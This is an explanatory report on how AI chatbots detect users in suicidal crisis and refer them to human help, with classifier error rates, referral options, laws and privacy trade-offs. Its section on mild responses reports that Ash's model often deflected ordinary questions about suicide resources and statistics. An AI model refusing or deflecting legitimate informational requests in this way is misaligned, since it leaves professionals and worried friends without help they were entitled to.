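The clinicians in the Ash audit assessed risk only from the conversations. If a user was suicidal but talked only about sleep, the clinicians would have found no risk, and the judge's failure to flag the conversation would have counted as a correct negative. Suppose that six of the other 594 conversations came from people in crisis who didn't mention it to Ash. The judge would have caught six of 12, a sensitivity of 50%, but the study would still have reported 100%.

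No study that takes its labels from transcripts can measure how well a classifier finds people who don't reveal their distress in the chat, however many conversations it includes. This matters more for a general chatbot than for Ash. People open Ash to talk about their mental health, and the audit included only those who trusted the company enough to share their data. A surgeon who uses ChatGPT to edit grant applications has much less reason to bring up how she is doing.

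Every record of this kind has its own gaps. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist. A study of her therapist's notes would probably have counted her as a negative, even though one using her chat log would have counted her as a true case.

Transcript labels can also be wrong in the other direction, if a clinician takes a short story for a confession.

To measure concealment, a deployer needs information from outside the conversation. It could invite a random sample of users to answer an anonymous questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and compare their answers with the classifier's flags. If 4% reported recent suicidal thoughts, as in Wu and colleagues' survey of pilots, 10,000 responses would yield about 400 cases, compared with six in the Ash sample. Some users would still hide suicidal thoughts, particularly if they doubted that a questionnaire linked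 to their chat account was anonymous. But soldiers revealed far more on anonymous forms than on named ones, so the method should find some people who tell the chatbot nothing.

### False alarms among 900 million users

The next table applies three sets of assumptions to 900 million weekly users. The assumptions for the first two rows are that 1.35 million people are in crisis, based on OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, and that the classifier catches 90% of them. The last row covers people who conceal their crisis from the chatbot. The assumptions there are that this group is a tenth as large and that the classifier catches half of it from indirect signs.

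| People to find | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350,000 who are open | 90% | 99% | 1,215,000 | 8,986,500 | 12% |
| 1,350,000 who are open | 90% | 99.9% | 1,215,000 | 898,650 | 57% |
| 135,000 who conceal | 50% | 99.9% | 67,500 | 899,865 | 7% |

At a specificity of 99%, there are more than seven false alarms for every correct flag. The judge in the Ash audit had a specificity of 99.2%, which is only slightly better. At a base rate of 0.15%, about 15% of its flags would be correct instead of 55%, even if it caught every real case.

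The result for concealed crises depends on a guess, because nobody knows how many users are in this group. If it were as large as the open group, 43% of the flags would be right. If it really is a tenth as large, a classifier would need a specificity of about 99.99% for half of its flags to be right. That allows roughly one false alarm a week for every 13,000 healthy users. No published test comes close to showing that a classifier can reach this specificity using indirect signs.

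False alarms also add up over time. If a classifier with 99.9% specificity checked each user weekly, and its mistakes were independent from one week to the next, about 5% of healthy users would be falsely flagged at least once in a year. At 99% specificity, about 41% would. Real mistakes are not independent. A crime novelist might set off the classifier every week, while most people never would. False flags would then affect fewer users, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

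Human review could remove many of these errors, but a company would need about 10,000 reviewers working 35 hours a week to handle the 2.1 million weekly flags in the table's second row, assuming each takes ten minutes to read. An automatic second check, like the one in Ash, is more realistic. Suppose the first model has a specificity of 99%, and the second removes nine in ten of its false alarms while keeping 95% of the correct flags. The share of flags that are right would rise from 12% to 56%. The second check adds little if both models make the same mistakes, such as flagging the same short story.

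### The older record of predicting suicide

Medical researchers had this problem when they tried to predict suicide from health records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review by Belsher and colleagues, evaluated models for large health systems, including those of the US military and Kaiser Permanente. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 80% but a positive predictive value of 1% or less, according to the summary in *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events because a model that labeled every patient as safe would be right almost every time.

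Such models can still identify a small group that accounts for much of the risk. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores preceded 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths. Yet of the patients in this group, only 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. A clinic could reasonably call all of these patients to check on them, but it could not justify hospitalizing them all.

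Newer methods have not solved the problem. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and found that the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45–82% and a specificity of 91–95%. As a practical example, they considered an algorithm whose flag multiplies a person's estimated odds of the outcome by ten, which is slightly better than the averages they found.

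| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Chance after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| More self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

They concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommended that hospitals assess the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm and offer all of them effective aftercare.

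A chatbot classifier has an easier task in one respect, because it looks for something the user has already written, whereas these algorithms are meant to predict what a person will do months later. The judge's 55% in the Ash sample therefore can't be compared with the 0.26% of high-risk patients who died, and it doesn't mean that half of the flagged users would have attempted suicide. Health records also contain little about people who avoid doctors, so they would be a poor way to find a pilot who keeps his depression out of his medical file.

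### What a flag sets off

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens next. Acting on a flag is worthwhile when

correct flags × benefit to each person > false alarms × harm to each person

When 12% of flags are correct, there are about seven false alarms for each correct flag. For flagging to do more good than harm, the benefit to a person in crisis must therefore be at least seven times the harm to a person who is well. In the example with concealed crises, the benefit must be at least 13 times the harm.

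A private question from the chatbot could easily meet that standard. Most healthy users would answer it and move on, and someone in crisis might say something they had told nobody. The university students who answered questions about suicide in an online screen rarely reported a bad experience. If the flag instead led to a call to the police or a message to a relative, the same 13 to 1 ratio would mean needlessly alarming 13 families for each one that received a real warning, and some of those 13 users would stop trusting the chatbot. Users who choose the contact in advance, as with OpenAI's Trusted Contact, have accepted some of this risk.

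The formula assumes that acting on a correct flag helps. A message to an employer might get a suicidal pilot off the schedule, but it could also cost him his income and confirm his reasons for staying silent. If acting on correct flags does more harm than good to the people flagged, greater accuracy won't justify it.

Even a mild response can cause problems when a chatbot uses it too often. Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash's model without its other safeguards by asking for the best online resources for someone who has had suicidal thoughts. It answered directly in 25 of 100 attempts, compared with 93 for GPT-5. Asked for basic statistics, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year, it usually turned the conversation to the user. The researchers acknowledge that the model could be avoiding these questions indiscriminately. A doctor preparing a lecture would find this annoying, and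 a worried friend might leave without the information.

Strict thresholds can miss real crises. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that its testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen new accounts. OpenAI replied that most of the tests may have ended before the alerts became active. If a company waits for weeks of worrying messages before it alerts a parent, it will raise fewer false alarms, but the alert may come too late for a teenager who reveals a crisis only once.

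A deployer can set a lower threshold for asking the user a question than for contacting another person. The user's answer is a second test, but a denial is only weak evidence that the flag was wrong, because a pilot who has decided to tell nobody will say he is fine, as will nearly every healthy user.

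## How AI companies refer users to human help

An AI deployer that suspects a user is in crisis can do anything from adding a sentence to the chatbot's reply to calling the police. The table lists the main options, starting with the least intrusive.

| Step | Who learns of the crisis | Does a person review it first? | Consent | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion in the reply | Nobody new | No | User can ignore it | Most major chatbots |
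| Helpline banner | Nobody new, unless the user makes contact | No | User decides whether to call | Claude, ChatGPT |
| Written safety plan | Nobody new, unless the user shares it | No | User chooses to write it | Claude, through the nonprofit Koko |
| Live transfer to a counselor | The counselor | Depends on the design | User would agree at the time | No major company known in February 2026 |
| Message to a chosen person | Company reviewers, then that person | Yes | User and contact both agree in advance | ChatGPT |
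| Alert to a parent | The parent | Yes, in ChatGPT | Parent and teenager link accounts | ChatGPT; Meta has announced it |
| Call to emergency services | Police or medical staff | Depends on the design | None | No major company known in February 2026, for self-harm |

Each option looks different to someone protecting their reputation, such as a surgeon who is suicidal, has told nobody and doesn't intend to.

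### Suggestions in the reply

Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared six AI companies' published policies as of February 2026. Their paper, *AI and Suicide Prevention*, was written for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies. All the companies except DeepSeek had a public policy on self-harm, and most offered crisis resources. The policies differed on whether the chatbot should keep talking. Google's policy told Gemini to redirect a user at high risk to crisis resources and not continue the conversation, while ChatGPT offered calming exercises in addition to crisis resources. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending the conversation and displaying a phone number technically provides resources but falls short of good clinical practice.

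A chatbot can also recognize a crisis but give incomplete advice. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. Three language models graded the replies of 25 chatbots against these lists. The chatbots left out at least one recommended resource or safety step in 35.3% of the conversations where they fully recognized the crisis.

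Most of the incomplete replies still pointed to some human help. Only 5.5% of conversations with incomplete replies offered none at any point, or about 2% of all the conversations in which the chatbot recognized the crisis. The typical model met 46% of the clinicians' criteria for calming the situation and 70% of those for offering resources.

Rein and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also depend on the reply's length. A longer reply has room for more of the listed items, but a person in crisis may not read it. ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg six sensible steps, and her mother thinks the length of the list made it easy to ignore.

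The surgeon risks nothing by reading a suggestion, since nobody else sees it. But she already knows that therapists and helplines exist, so telling her about them will probably not help. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates, who favored smaller steps, such as asking the user who might be supportive or letting them rehearse what to say to that person. A chatbot could ask the surgeon what she fears would happen if she told someone, then help her write to a doctor outside her hospital. This approach is reasonable, but the study did not test it.

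### Helpline banners

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a separate detection system displays a banner when a conversation touches on suicide, self-harm or emotional distress, regardless of what Claude says in its reply. The banner links to helplines for the user's location, taken from a directory that the organization ThroughLine maintains. If the user dismisses the banner, it doesn't reappear for about two hours. Using or ignoring it doesn't affect the user's account, and Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helpline.

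According to Anthropic's published crisis protocol, the system also looks for users who are worried about someone else and for fiction that centers on suicide. The company would rather show the banner unnecessarily than miss someone, which makes sense because a novelist who doesn't need it can close it in a second. The protocol also mentions internal procedures for concerns that reach Anthropic in other ways, such as a report from another person, but it doesn't describe what staff may do in those cases.

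Showing someone a helpline number is useful only if it makes them more likely to get help, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterward, not even those whose chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One found the repeated advice frustrating and went to sleep without calling.

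After the conversation, 22% of the 53 respondents used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. But the survey had no comparison group, so some of them might have done the same without a chatbot. The respondents were volunteers recruited through a mental health charity, and most were satisfied with the chatbot they had used. Only four said they had been actively suicidal, so a helpline may not have seemed relevant to many of the others. Even in a random sample of this size, finding no helpline callers would be compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

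A Dutch trial gives stronger evidence about people at high risk. Each month, about 3,800 people complete an anonymous self-test on the website of the national suicide prevention helpline. About 70% of them score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% continue to the page about contacting the helpline.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tried to raise that share in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*. They recruited test-takers who had severe suicidal thoughts but did not expect to contact the helpline, and asked them why not. The website then randomly showed each person either general advice or a message that addressed their reason, with quotations from a counselor and from someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone could choose between a button marked "exit" and one that led to the helpline.

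| | Tailored message | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 610 | 612 |
| Completed the trial | 369 | 403 |
| Clicked through to the helpline | 122 | 144 |
| Share of those who completed | 33.1% | 35.7% |

The tailored message made no clear difference to clicks. People who received it said they were slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, but the service is anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether they did.

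About a third of each group clicked, although all had said they were unlikely to make contact, and this may be the more interesting result. Asking people for a reason and then having them choose between two buttons may have mattered more than the wording of the advice. Other explanations are possible, since these people had volunteered for a study and more than a third dropped out. If none of the dropouts clicked, the click rates were 20% and 24%. An AI company could test this cheaply by randomly showing some users the usual banner and others a direct choice.

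The Dutch researchers took the idea of a tailored message from an earlier experiment in Koko's app. A review, *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care*, credits the app with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services but doesn't give the starting rate. If the increase is relative and 10% of users would have contacted a service anyway, that would be about two more people in every 100.

Contacting a helpline does not guarantee further care either. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, includes a US study of callers to the national helpline. Of the suicidal or crisis callers whom the helpline referred to mental health care, 44% used it. Callers who had health insurance or were already in treatment were more likely to do so. If 10% of the people who saw a banner called, and the helpline referred them all, between four and five in every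 100 who saw it would receive care. The call can still help the others, since Ajmani and colleagues cite research that helplines reduce the immediate risk for people who use them.

The reasons the Dutch participants gave suggest how the surgeon might respond. The most common, at 27%, was that their problems were not serious enough, although all of them had scored in the severe range. Someone who still operates successfully every day could easily believe the same. Another 12% preferred to solve the problem themselves, and the surgeon may have built her career on doing so. A further 11% were afraid that people would find out. That fear is easier to address, because she can call or text a helpline without giving her name. However, helplines may break confidentiality and contact others if they believe someone is in immediate danger, and a careful person will want to know that before she calls.

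### Safety plans

A safety plan is a short document in which a person records their warning signs, what helps them cope, whom they can contact and how to make their surroundings safer. People usually write it while they are fairly calm so that they can use it when they are distressed. Claude's crisis resources include a link to a version by Koko, which takes about five minutes to write and doesn't require an account. Koko does not see the user's conversations with Claude.

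Writing a plan may be the easiest step for the surgeon to accept. It doesn't require her to speak to anyone or admit that she needs treatment, and it fits her wish to handle things herself. The section on people to contact is harder. If she has told nobody, she may leave it blank or list people she would never call, and the plan will then do little to end her isolation.

Most of the evidence for safety plans comes from settings where a patient and a clinician write the plan together. The clinician can notice an empty section and ask about it, which a web form can do only in a limited way. Anthropic calls safety planning "widely recommended" but doesn't cite a trial of Koko's version or report how many users finish it. Koko promises anonymity, so it can't contact people later unless they choose to leave an address, which makes long-term results hard to measure.

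### Live transfer to a counselor

Clinicians call it a "warm handoff" when one professional personally introduces a patient to the next instead of giving them a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study of adolescents with depression and anxiety in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral. But the mental health service in that study was in the same clinic as the referring doctors. A chatbot would have to find a counselor who was available at any hour, in the user's country, and who spoke the user's language.

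As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected users at risk of suicide directly to human support. Participants in a March 2026 workshop, who included staff from AI companies, called handing users over to people a core design problem that was largely unsolved. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* adds that this is especially difficult when users would rather talk to the AI than to a human. Many people in the survey of 53 chatbot users had that preference. A third had chosen a chatbot because they feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter because they didn't want to be a burden.

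The design could remove some of these obstacles. A counselor could join by text in the same window, see the earlier conversation only if the user agreed, and never learn the user's name. UC San Diego's screening program already offers its staff anonymous written exchanges with counselors, although the replies are not immediate. The surgeon might accept a text conversation because it would be a smaller step than a phone call and would not involve her hospital. The main obstacle for a company would be finding enough counselors. By OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them had accepted a transfer, counselors would have had 12,000 extra conversations a week.

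### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's Trusted Contact is the clearest example of a chatbot company telling another person about an adult user's crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on May 7, 2026, and the company's help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, fills in the details:

1. **Nomination.** The user enters the name and email address of one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
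2. **Acceptance.** That person receives an invitation that explains the role and must accept it within a week. Otherwise, the feature stays off and the user can choose someone else.
3. **Automated flag.** OpenAI's monitoring system looks for conversations about suicide or self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. **Warning.** ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
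5. **Human review.** A small team of trained people reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.
6. **Notice.** If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It says that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and encourages the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the conversation.

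The human review should prevent some needless alarms. The warning lets users reach the contact before OpenAI does and makes the message less of a surprise. But it also shows users what kind of statement sets off a review, so someone who regrets having agreed can avoid such statements. The one-hour target applies only to the review, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

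Few people can benefit from ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature if they don't know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a producer who had never used ChatGPT opened an account, and nothing during setup mentioned the feature. When she asked about it in a voice chat, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. It didn't confirm that the feature existed until the reporter corrected it. The reporter, her editor and several other existing users had never received a notice about the feature either.

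This was an informal test with a single new account, but OpenAI did not dispute the main points. It told NPR that the feature was not yet available in voice chat and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but has not published how many users have a contact, how many notices it has sent or what the contacts did next.

The experts NPR consulted saw some value in the feature but had different reservations. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins would ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who also read Rottenberg's chat log, found the setup simple but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. People with experience of suicidal thoughts had told her in focus groups that they wanted such an option so they could choose someone while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman,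 who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot's prompt would persuade people who had never told anyone. She said that many of them believe they are a burden, and that a trained clinician can help them work out whom to choose in a way a chatbot can't.

These views can be reconciled because they concern different people. The people in Whiteside's focus groups were already in peer support groups, so they had told someone about their suicidal thoughts. Lockman was describing people who, like the surgeon, had told no one.

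For the surgeon, setting up a trusted contact would itself mean disclosing that she may need help. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises users to speak to the person first and suggests saying that they sometimes find it difficult to ask for help. The surgeon has avoided that conversation for months. If she later removes the contact, ChatGPT informs that person too, which could prompt questions. She might still agree if she could choose an old friend outside medicine, because notices would not go to her hospital or her licensing board.

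Sophie Rottenberg's parents and best friend didn't know she was suicidal. They would have learned it from a notice, but nobody knows whether she would have named any of them as a contact.

OpenAI could ask every new user for a contact, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact, so that naming one would reveal nothing about the user's health. Residents at Riverside Community Hospital had much less reason to hide counseling once the hospital had booked a session for everyone. Some users would skip the question or answer carelessly, but more people would have a contact before they needed one.

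Trusted Contact works only in personal accounts, not in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, which matters particularly for people in demanding jobs. A lawyer who uses the firm's account all day and one night confides in ChatGPT on that account has no contact that OpenAI could notify.

### Alerts to parents

Alerts about teenagers came before Trusted Contact and require less agreement from the user. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that parents would be able to link their account to that of a child aged 13 or older through an email invitation, and be notified if the system detected that the child was in acute distress. When OpenAI launched these controls later that year, it said that trained staff would review a case before alerting the parents. In July 2026, Meta said it would also alert parents if a teenager discussed suicide or self-harm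 with Meta AI (Constantin, *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI*, 2026).

The case for alerting a teenager's parents is stronger than the case for alerting an adult's relatives, because parents are responsible for their children and can take them to a doctor. But a student with top grades who dreads disappointing her parents can avoid alerts by using a different chatbot or an account they don't know about. Parents also contribute to some teenagers' distress. One adult in the survey of 53 had turned to a chatbot because of distress connected with being LGBTQ+, and had not come out to a family and social circle they described as judgmental. Even an alert that revealed only the risk of suicide could lead to questions that someone in that position could not safely answer.

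The alerts also have to arrive, which they did not in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of new ChatGPT accounts.

### Emergency services

Calling the police or an ambulance is the only step in the table that can send someone to the user without anyone's cooperation. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might report threats against other people to the police but did not refer cases of self-harm to them, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that did so.

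Crisis helplines sometimes call emergency services when they judge that a caller is in imminent danger, a contentious practice known as active rescue. People who have experienced suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that it can go badly, especially for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Some avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Saltz and Leibowicz give no figures for how often a police visit harms someone or saves a life, so their account doesn't show how large the danger is.

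A chatbot company would probably make more mistakes than a helpline if it sent police to users. A counselor can ask questions before deciding, whereas a company may have only text that could be fiction. It may also know only roughly where the user is, and could send officers to the wrong address.

The surgeon would have the most to fear from this step. Neighbors might see the police arrive, and an ambulance could take her to the emergency department where her colleagues work. A pilot would have to report a resulting psychiatric evaluation at the next medical examination. If professionals believed that a chatbot might call the police, many would stop telling it anything, including those who were not in immediate danger. A call could still be justified when someone has described an attempt already under way and given a location, but it would be much harder to justify on a classifier's flag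 alone.

### What the law requires

New York and California require some chatbot operators to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect on November 5, 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 line.

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", meaning systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It requires operators to:

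- maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm
- show a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line
- publish details of the protocol on their website
- from July 1, 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notices they issued, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation.

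A banner can satisfy the referral requirement in both states. Neither law requires an operator to offer a safety plan, transfer the user to a counselor or notify anyone else. Ajmani and colleagues criticize rules like these for treating a crisis as something to detect and redirect, when many users are not yet ready to call anyone. Partnership on AI warns that requirements in different places may contradict one another or lack supporting evidence.

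California's annual reports will give the public its first regular figures on these referrals, but a count of notices doesn't show whether anyone called a helpline. A high count could mean that many of a company's users are in crisis or that its classifier often flags people writing fiction. The reports would be more useful if they included the share of users who clicked through to a helpline, which companies can measure without identifying anyone.

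Both laws also leave out many tools used only for work. New York exempts systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, and California exempts chatbots used only for a business's operations. A hospital's in-house assistant could therefore fall outside both laws, even if a doctor tells it she wants to die.

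## Privacy, trust and the law on monitoring users

Monitoring for signs of crisis works only if users keep writing candidly. If people learn that a stranger may read their messages, or that a relative may hear about them, some may stop confiding. The company would then miss the warning signs, and those users might lose the only place where they talked about their distress. Nobody has measured how many chatbot users would react this way, but there are several kinds of indirect evidence.

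### Do people confide more in machines?

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a health interview with an animated character. The character asked about sleep, symptoms and what they were proud of. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the character, and others that a colleague in another room was watching them and choosing its questions. Regardless of what participants were told, a person controlled the character in some interviews and software controlled it in the rest. This design separates the effect of believing that someone is watching from the effect of actually being watched.

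Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged, and their questionnaire answers showed less effort to look good. Who actually controlled the character affected neither result. The effect on fear was modest, with average scores of 16.5 and 18.6. The paper reports an effect size of 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistics imply about 0.4. The researchers excluded 94 participants, most of them because they misidentified who was supposed to be in control, so the result applies to people who believe what they are told about who is watching.

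The conference paper measured how afraid people felt, not how much they disclosed. In a journal article, also from 2014, the same team reported that observers rated the "computer" group as more willing to disclose. Lucas told USC, the researchers' university, that what people will admit in person differs from what they will admit anonymously.

A later pair of studies tested the idea on US service members, who have more to lose by disclosing symptoms. According to Open Minds' *Virtual Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder*, the 29 active-duty participants in the first study reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on either the official post-deployment health assessment or an anonymous version of it. In the second, larger study, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. An interviewer who builds rapport and asks follow-up questions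 may also draw out more than a form does, regardless of who sees the answers.

A monitored chatbot falls between the two situations in the 2014 experiment, because software writes the replies but a person may read the conversation later. Gratch and colleagues describe a closer parallel, an older survey technique in which respondents wrote their answers on a separate sheet and sealed it in an envelope. Respondents were more honest this way than when they answered the interviewer directly, even though they knew that someone would eventually read the sheet. Delayed review by a stranger may therefore deter people less than a live observer does, but a user who expects the stranger to contact someone has more to fear than a survey respondent.

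A chatbot's memory may also affect how comfortable people are confiding in it. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had people talk to a chatbot on two days, once about loneliness and once about hobbies. One version introduced itself as a stranger that would forget the conversation, and the other as a companion that would remember it. People who discussed loneliness first felt more comfortable with the stranger. Those who discussed hobbies first were about as comfortable with either version, and enjoyed talking to the companion more. Someone who uses a chatbot for months of routine work before confiding in it resembles the second group, so its memory may not discourage them.

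The researchers logged the conversations in both versions, although they did not read them. Users of a commercial chatbot have no better way than the participants did to check a promise that their conversations will not be kept.

### How users feel about bringing in another person

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Most (71.3%) were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so lack of care was not their main reason for using a chatbot. The most common reason, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. About a fifth (21.3%) feared what would happen if they told a professional. One feared that a hospital stay would leave their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, without care.

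The participants ranked possible responses to a hypothetical disclosure of suicidal thoughts. They generally wanted the chatbot to acknowledge the disclosure and then offer crisis resources. They were divided over an immediate handover to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year had the strongest preference for resources or a handover rather than continued conversation, and those with two or more signs of high risk had the weakest.

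This is awkward for companies, because the people an alert is meant to help seem to want it least. Yet at least 70% of the at-risk participants wanted some redirection toward human support. They seem to object to losing control over when it happens and who is involved. Similarly, Ajmani and colleagues found that people who had used chatbots in a crisis were willing to accept help but very wary of the human services that provide it.

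Neither survey shows whether people would stop confiding. One participant in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025) was so annoyed by pop-ups asking "Do you need help?" that they searched for information about suicide and self-harm in a private browser window. Others may be candid because they think their conversations are better protected than they are. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports that users described chatbots as free of judgment or consequences, although US medical privacy rules don't cover the conversations and courts can order companies to hand them over.

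No published experiment seems to have told some chatbot users that a person may review their messages, told others nothing, and compared what they wrote. How much deterrence a company could tolerate depends on how well its alerts work. Suppose that 10% of people who confide in a chatbot get human help when there are no alerts, that 15% do when there are, and that only 2% of those who stop confiding get help. These numbers are invented. Alerts then help more people overall as long as the share who stop confiding is below:

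(15% − 10%) / (15% − 2%) ≈ 38%

If alerts raised the share who get help from 10% to only 11%, the limit would fall to about 11%. A company can't know whether it is above or below the limit without measuring both numbers.

### Samaritans Radar

The British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched a free Twitter tool called Samaritans Radar on October 29, 2014. Users signed up to monitor the accounts they followed. The tool searched those accounts' tweets for phrases suggesting that someone was struggling to cope, then emailed the user a link to any matching tweet with advice on how to offer support. The charity suspended the tool after nine days and closed it permanently in March 2015.

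Samaritans' Radar app monitored people without asking or telling them. Twitter users with mental health problems warned that others would censor their own tweets and lose a place where they found support. Bullies could also use the alerts to learn when a target was at their lowest. BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reports that users mocked the tool for its false positives, and that a data protection specialist doubted that anyone had properly assessed its effect on privacy. The charity has not published how many alerts were wrong.

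The charity first defended the tool by arguing that it was not responsible for the data under data protection law, and that protecting people's vital interests would probably exempt it anyway. Three days later it suspended the tool. The tweets were already public, so the case shows that people can object to monitoring even when it reveals nothing secret. Posting publicly is different from having software pick out your worst moments and send them to a particular person. Trusted Contact avoids the most obvious mistake by letting the person at risk choose who receives the alert.

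### Monitoring of school accounts

US schools have monitored students on a much larger scale. Thousands of districts use software such as Gaggle, Lightspeed Alert and GoGuardian Beacon to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might harm themselves or others. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* identified 14 companies that sell such services. Of these, 86% monitor students around the clock and 71% use AI to flag them.

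The companies keep their error rates private, so most of the public figures come from journalists. The Kansas and Florida figures are from Lurye's *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025), and the Washington State figures are from *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, by The Seattle Times and The Associated Press. The Missouri case is from Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024), which summarizes a New York Times investigation.

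| Place | Alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 in 10 months | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework |
| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | 72 led to involuntary hospitalization |
| Vancouver, Washington | Nearly 2,200 students in a year | About 10% of the district's students |
| A school in Missouri | 26 waiting one morning | Students had been researching suicide for a class |

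In Lawrence, a little over a third of the alerts concerned real problems, including bullying and threats as well as suicide risk. One student there said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

Schools' responses to the alerts did more harm than the number of false alarms. In Missouri, police woke a 16-year-old and her family at night because of a poem. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old over an offensive joke in a chat, and her mother says she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended. But police involvement is fairly common. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 44% of teachers knew of at least one student whom the police had contacted after an alert, according to WHYY.

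Monitoring also collects sensitive documents that can leak. *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that when reporters asked Vancouver's school district for records, they accidentally gained access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents that anyone with the link could open.

Supporters of monitoring have some evidence that it helps. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a counselor in Vancouver valued even false alarms as a chance to get to know a student. The strongest statistical result comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint that compared 65 counties where schools used Beacon with 1,236 others. Youth suicide rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021–22 they were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties.

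The software alone is unlikely to explain that difference, because Beacon would have had to prevent about one in four youth suicides. Districts that bought it may also have hired more counselors or recovered faster from the pandemic. The abstract includes a warning against firm causal conclusions. GoGuardian (2025) also uses the words "we analyzed", which suggests that the company helped study its own product.

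Independent evidence that school monitoring programs help students is lacking. A 2023 report by RAND, a research institute, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, according to The Independent. The researchers wrote in Time that nobody had studied how many at-risk students the programs missed, or what happened to students after an alert. RAND still considers the programs potentially useful and advises schools to tell students and caregivers about them, according to K-12 Dive.

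The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank, warned that monitored students might hesitate to search for help on school devices. This is plausible, but no one has measured the effect on students or on chatbot users.

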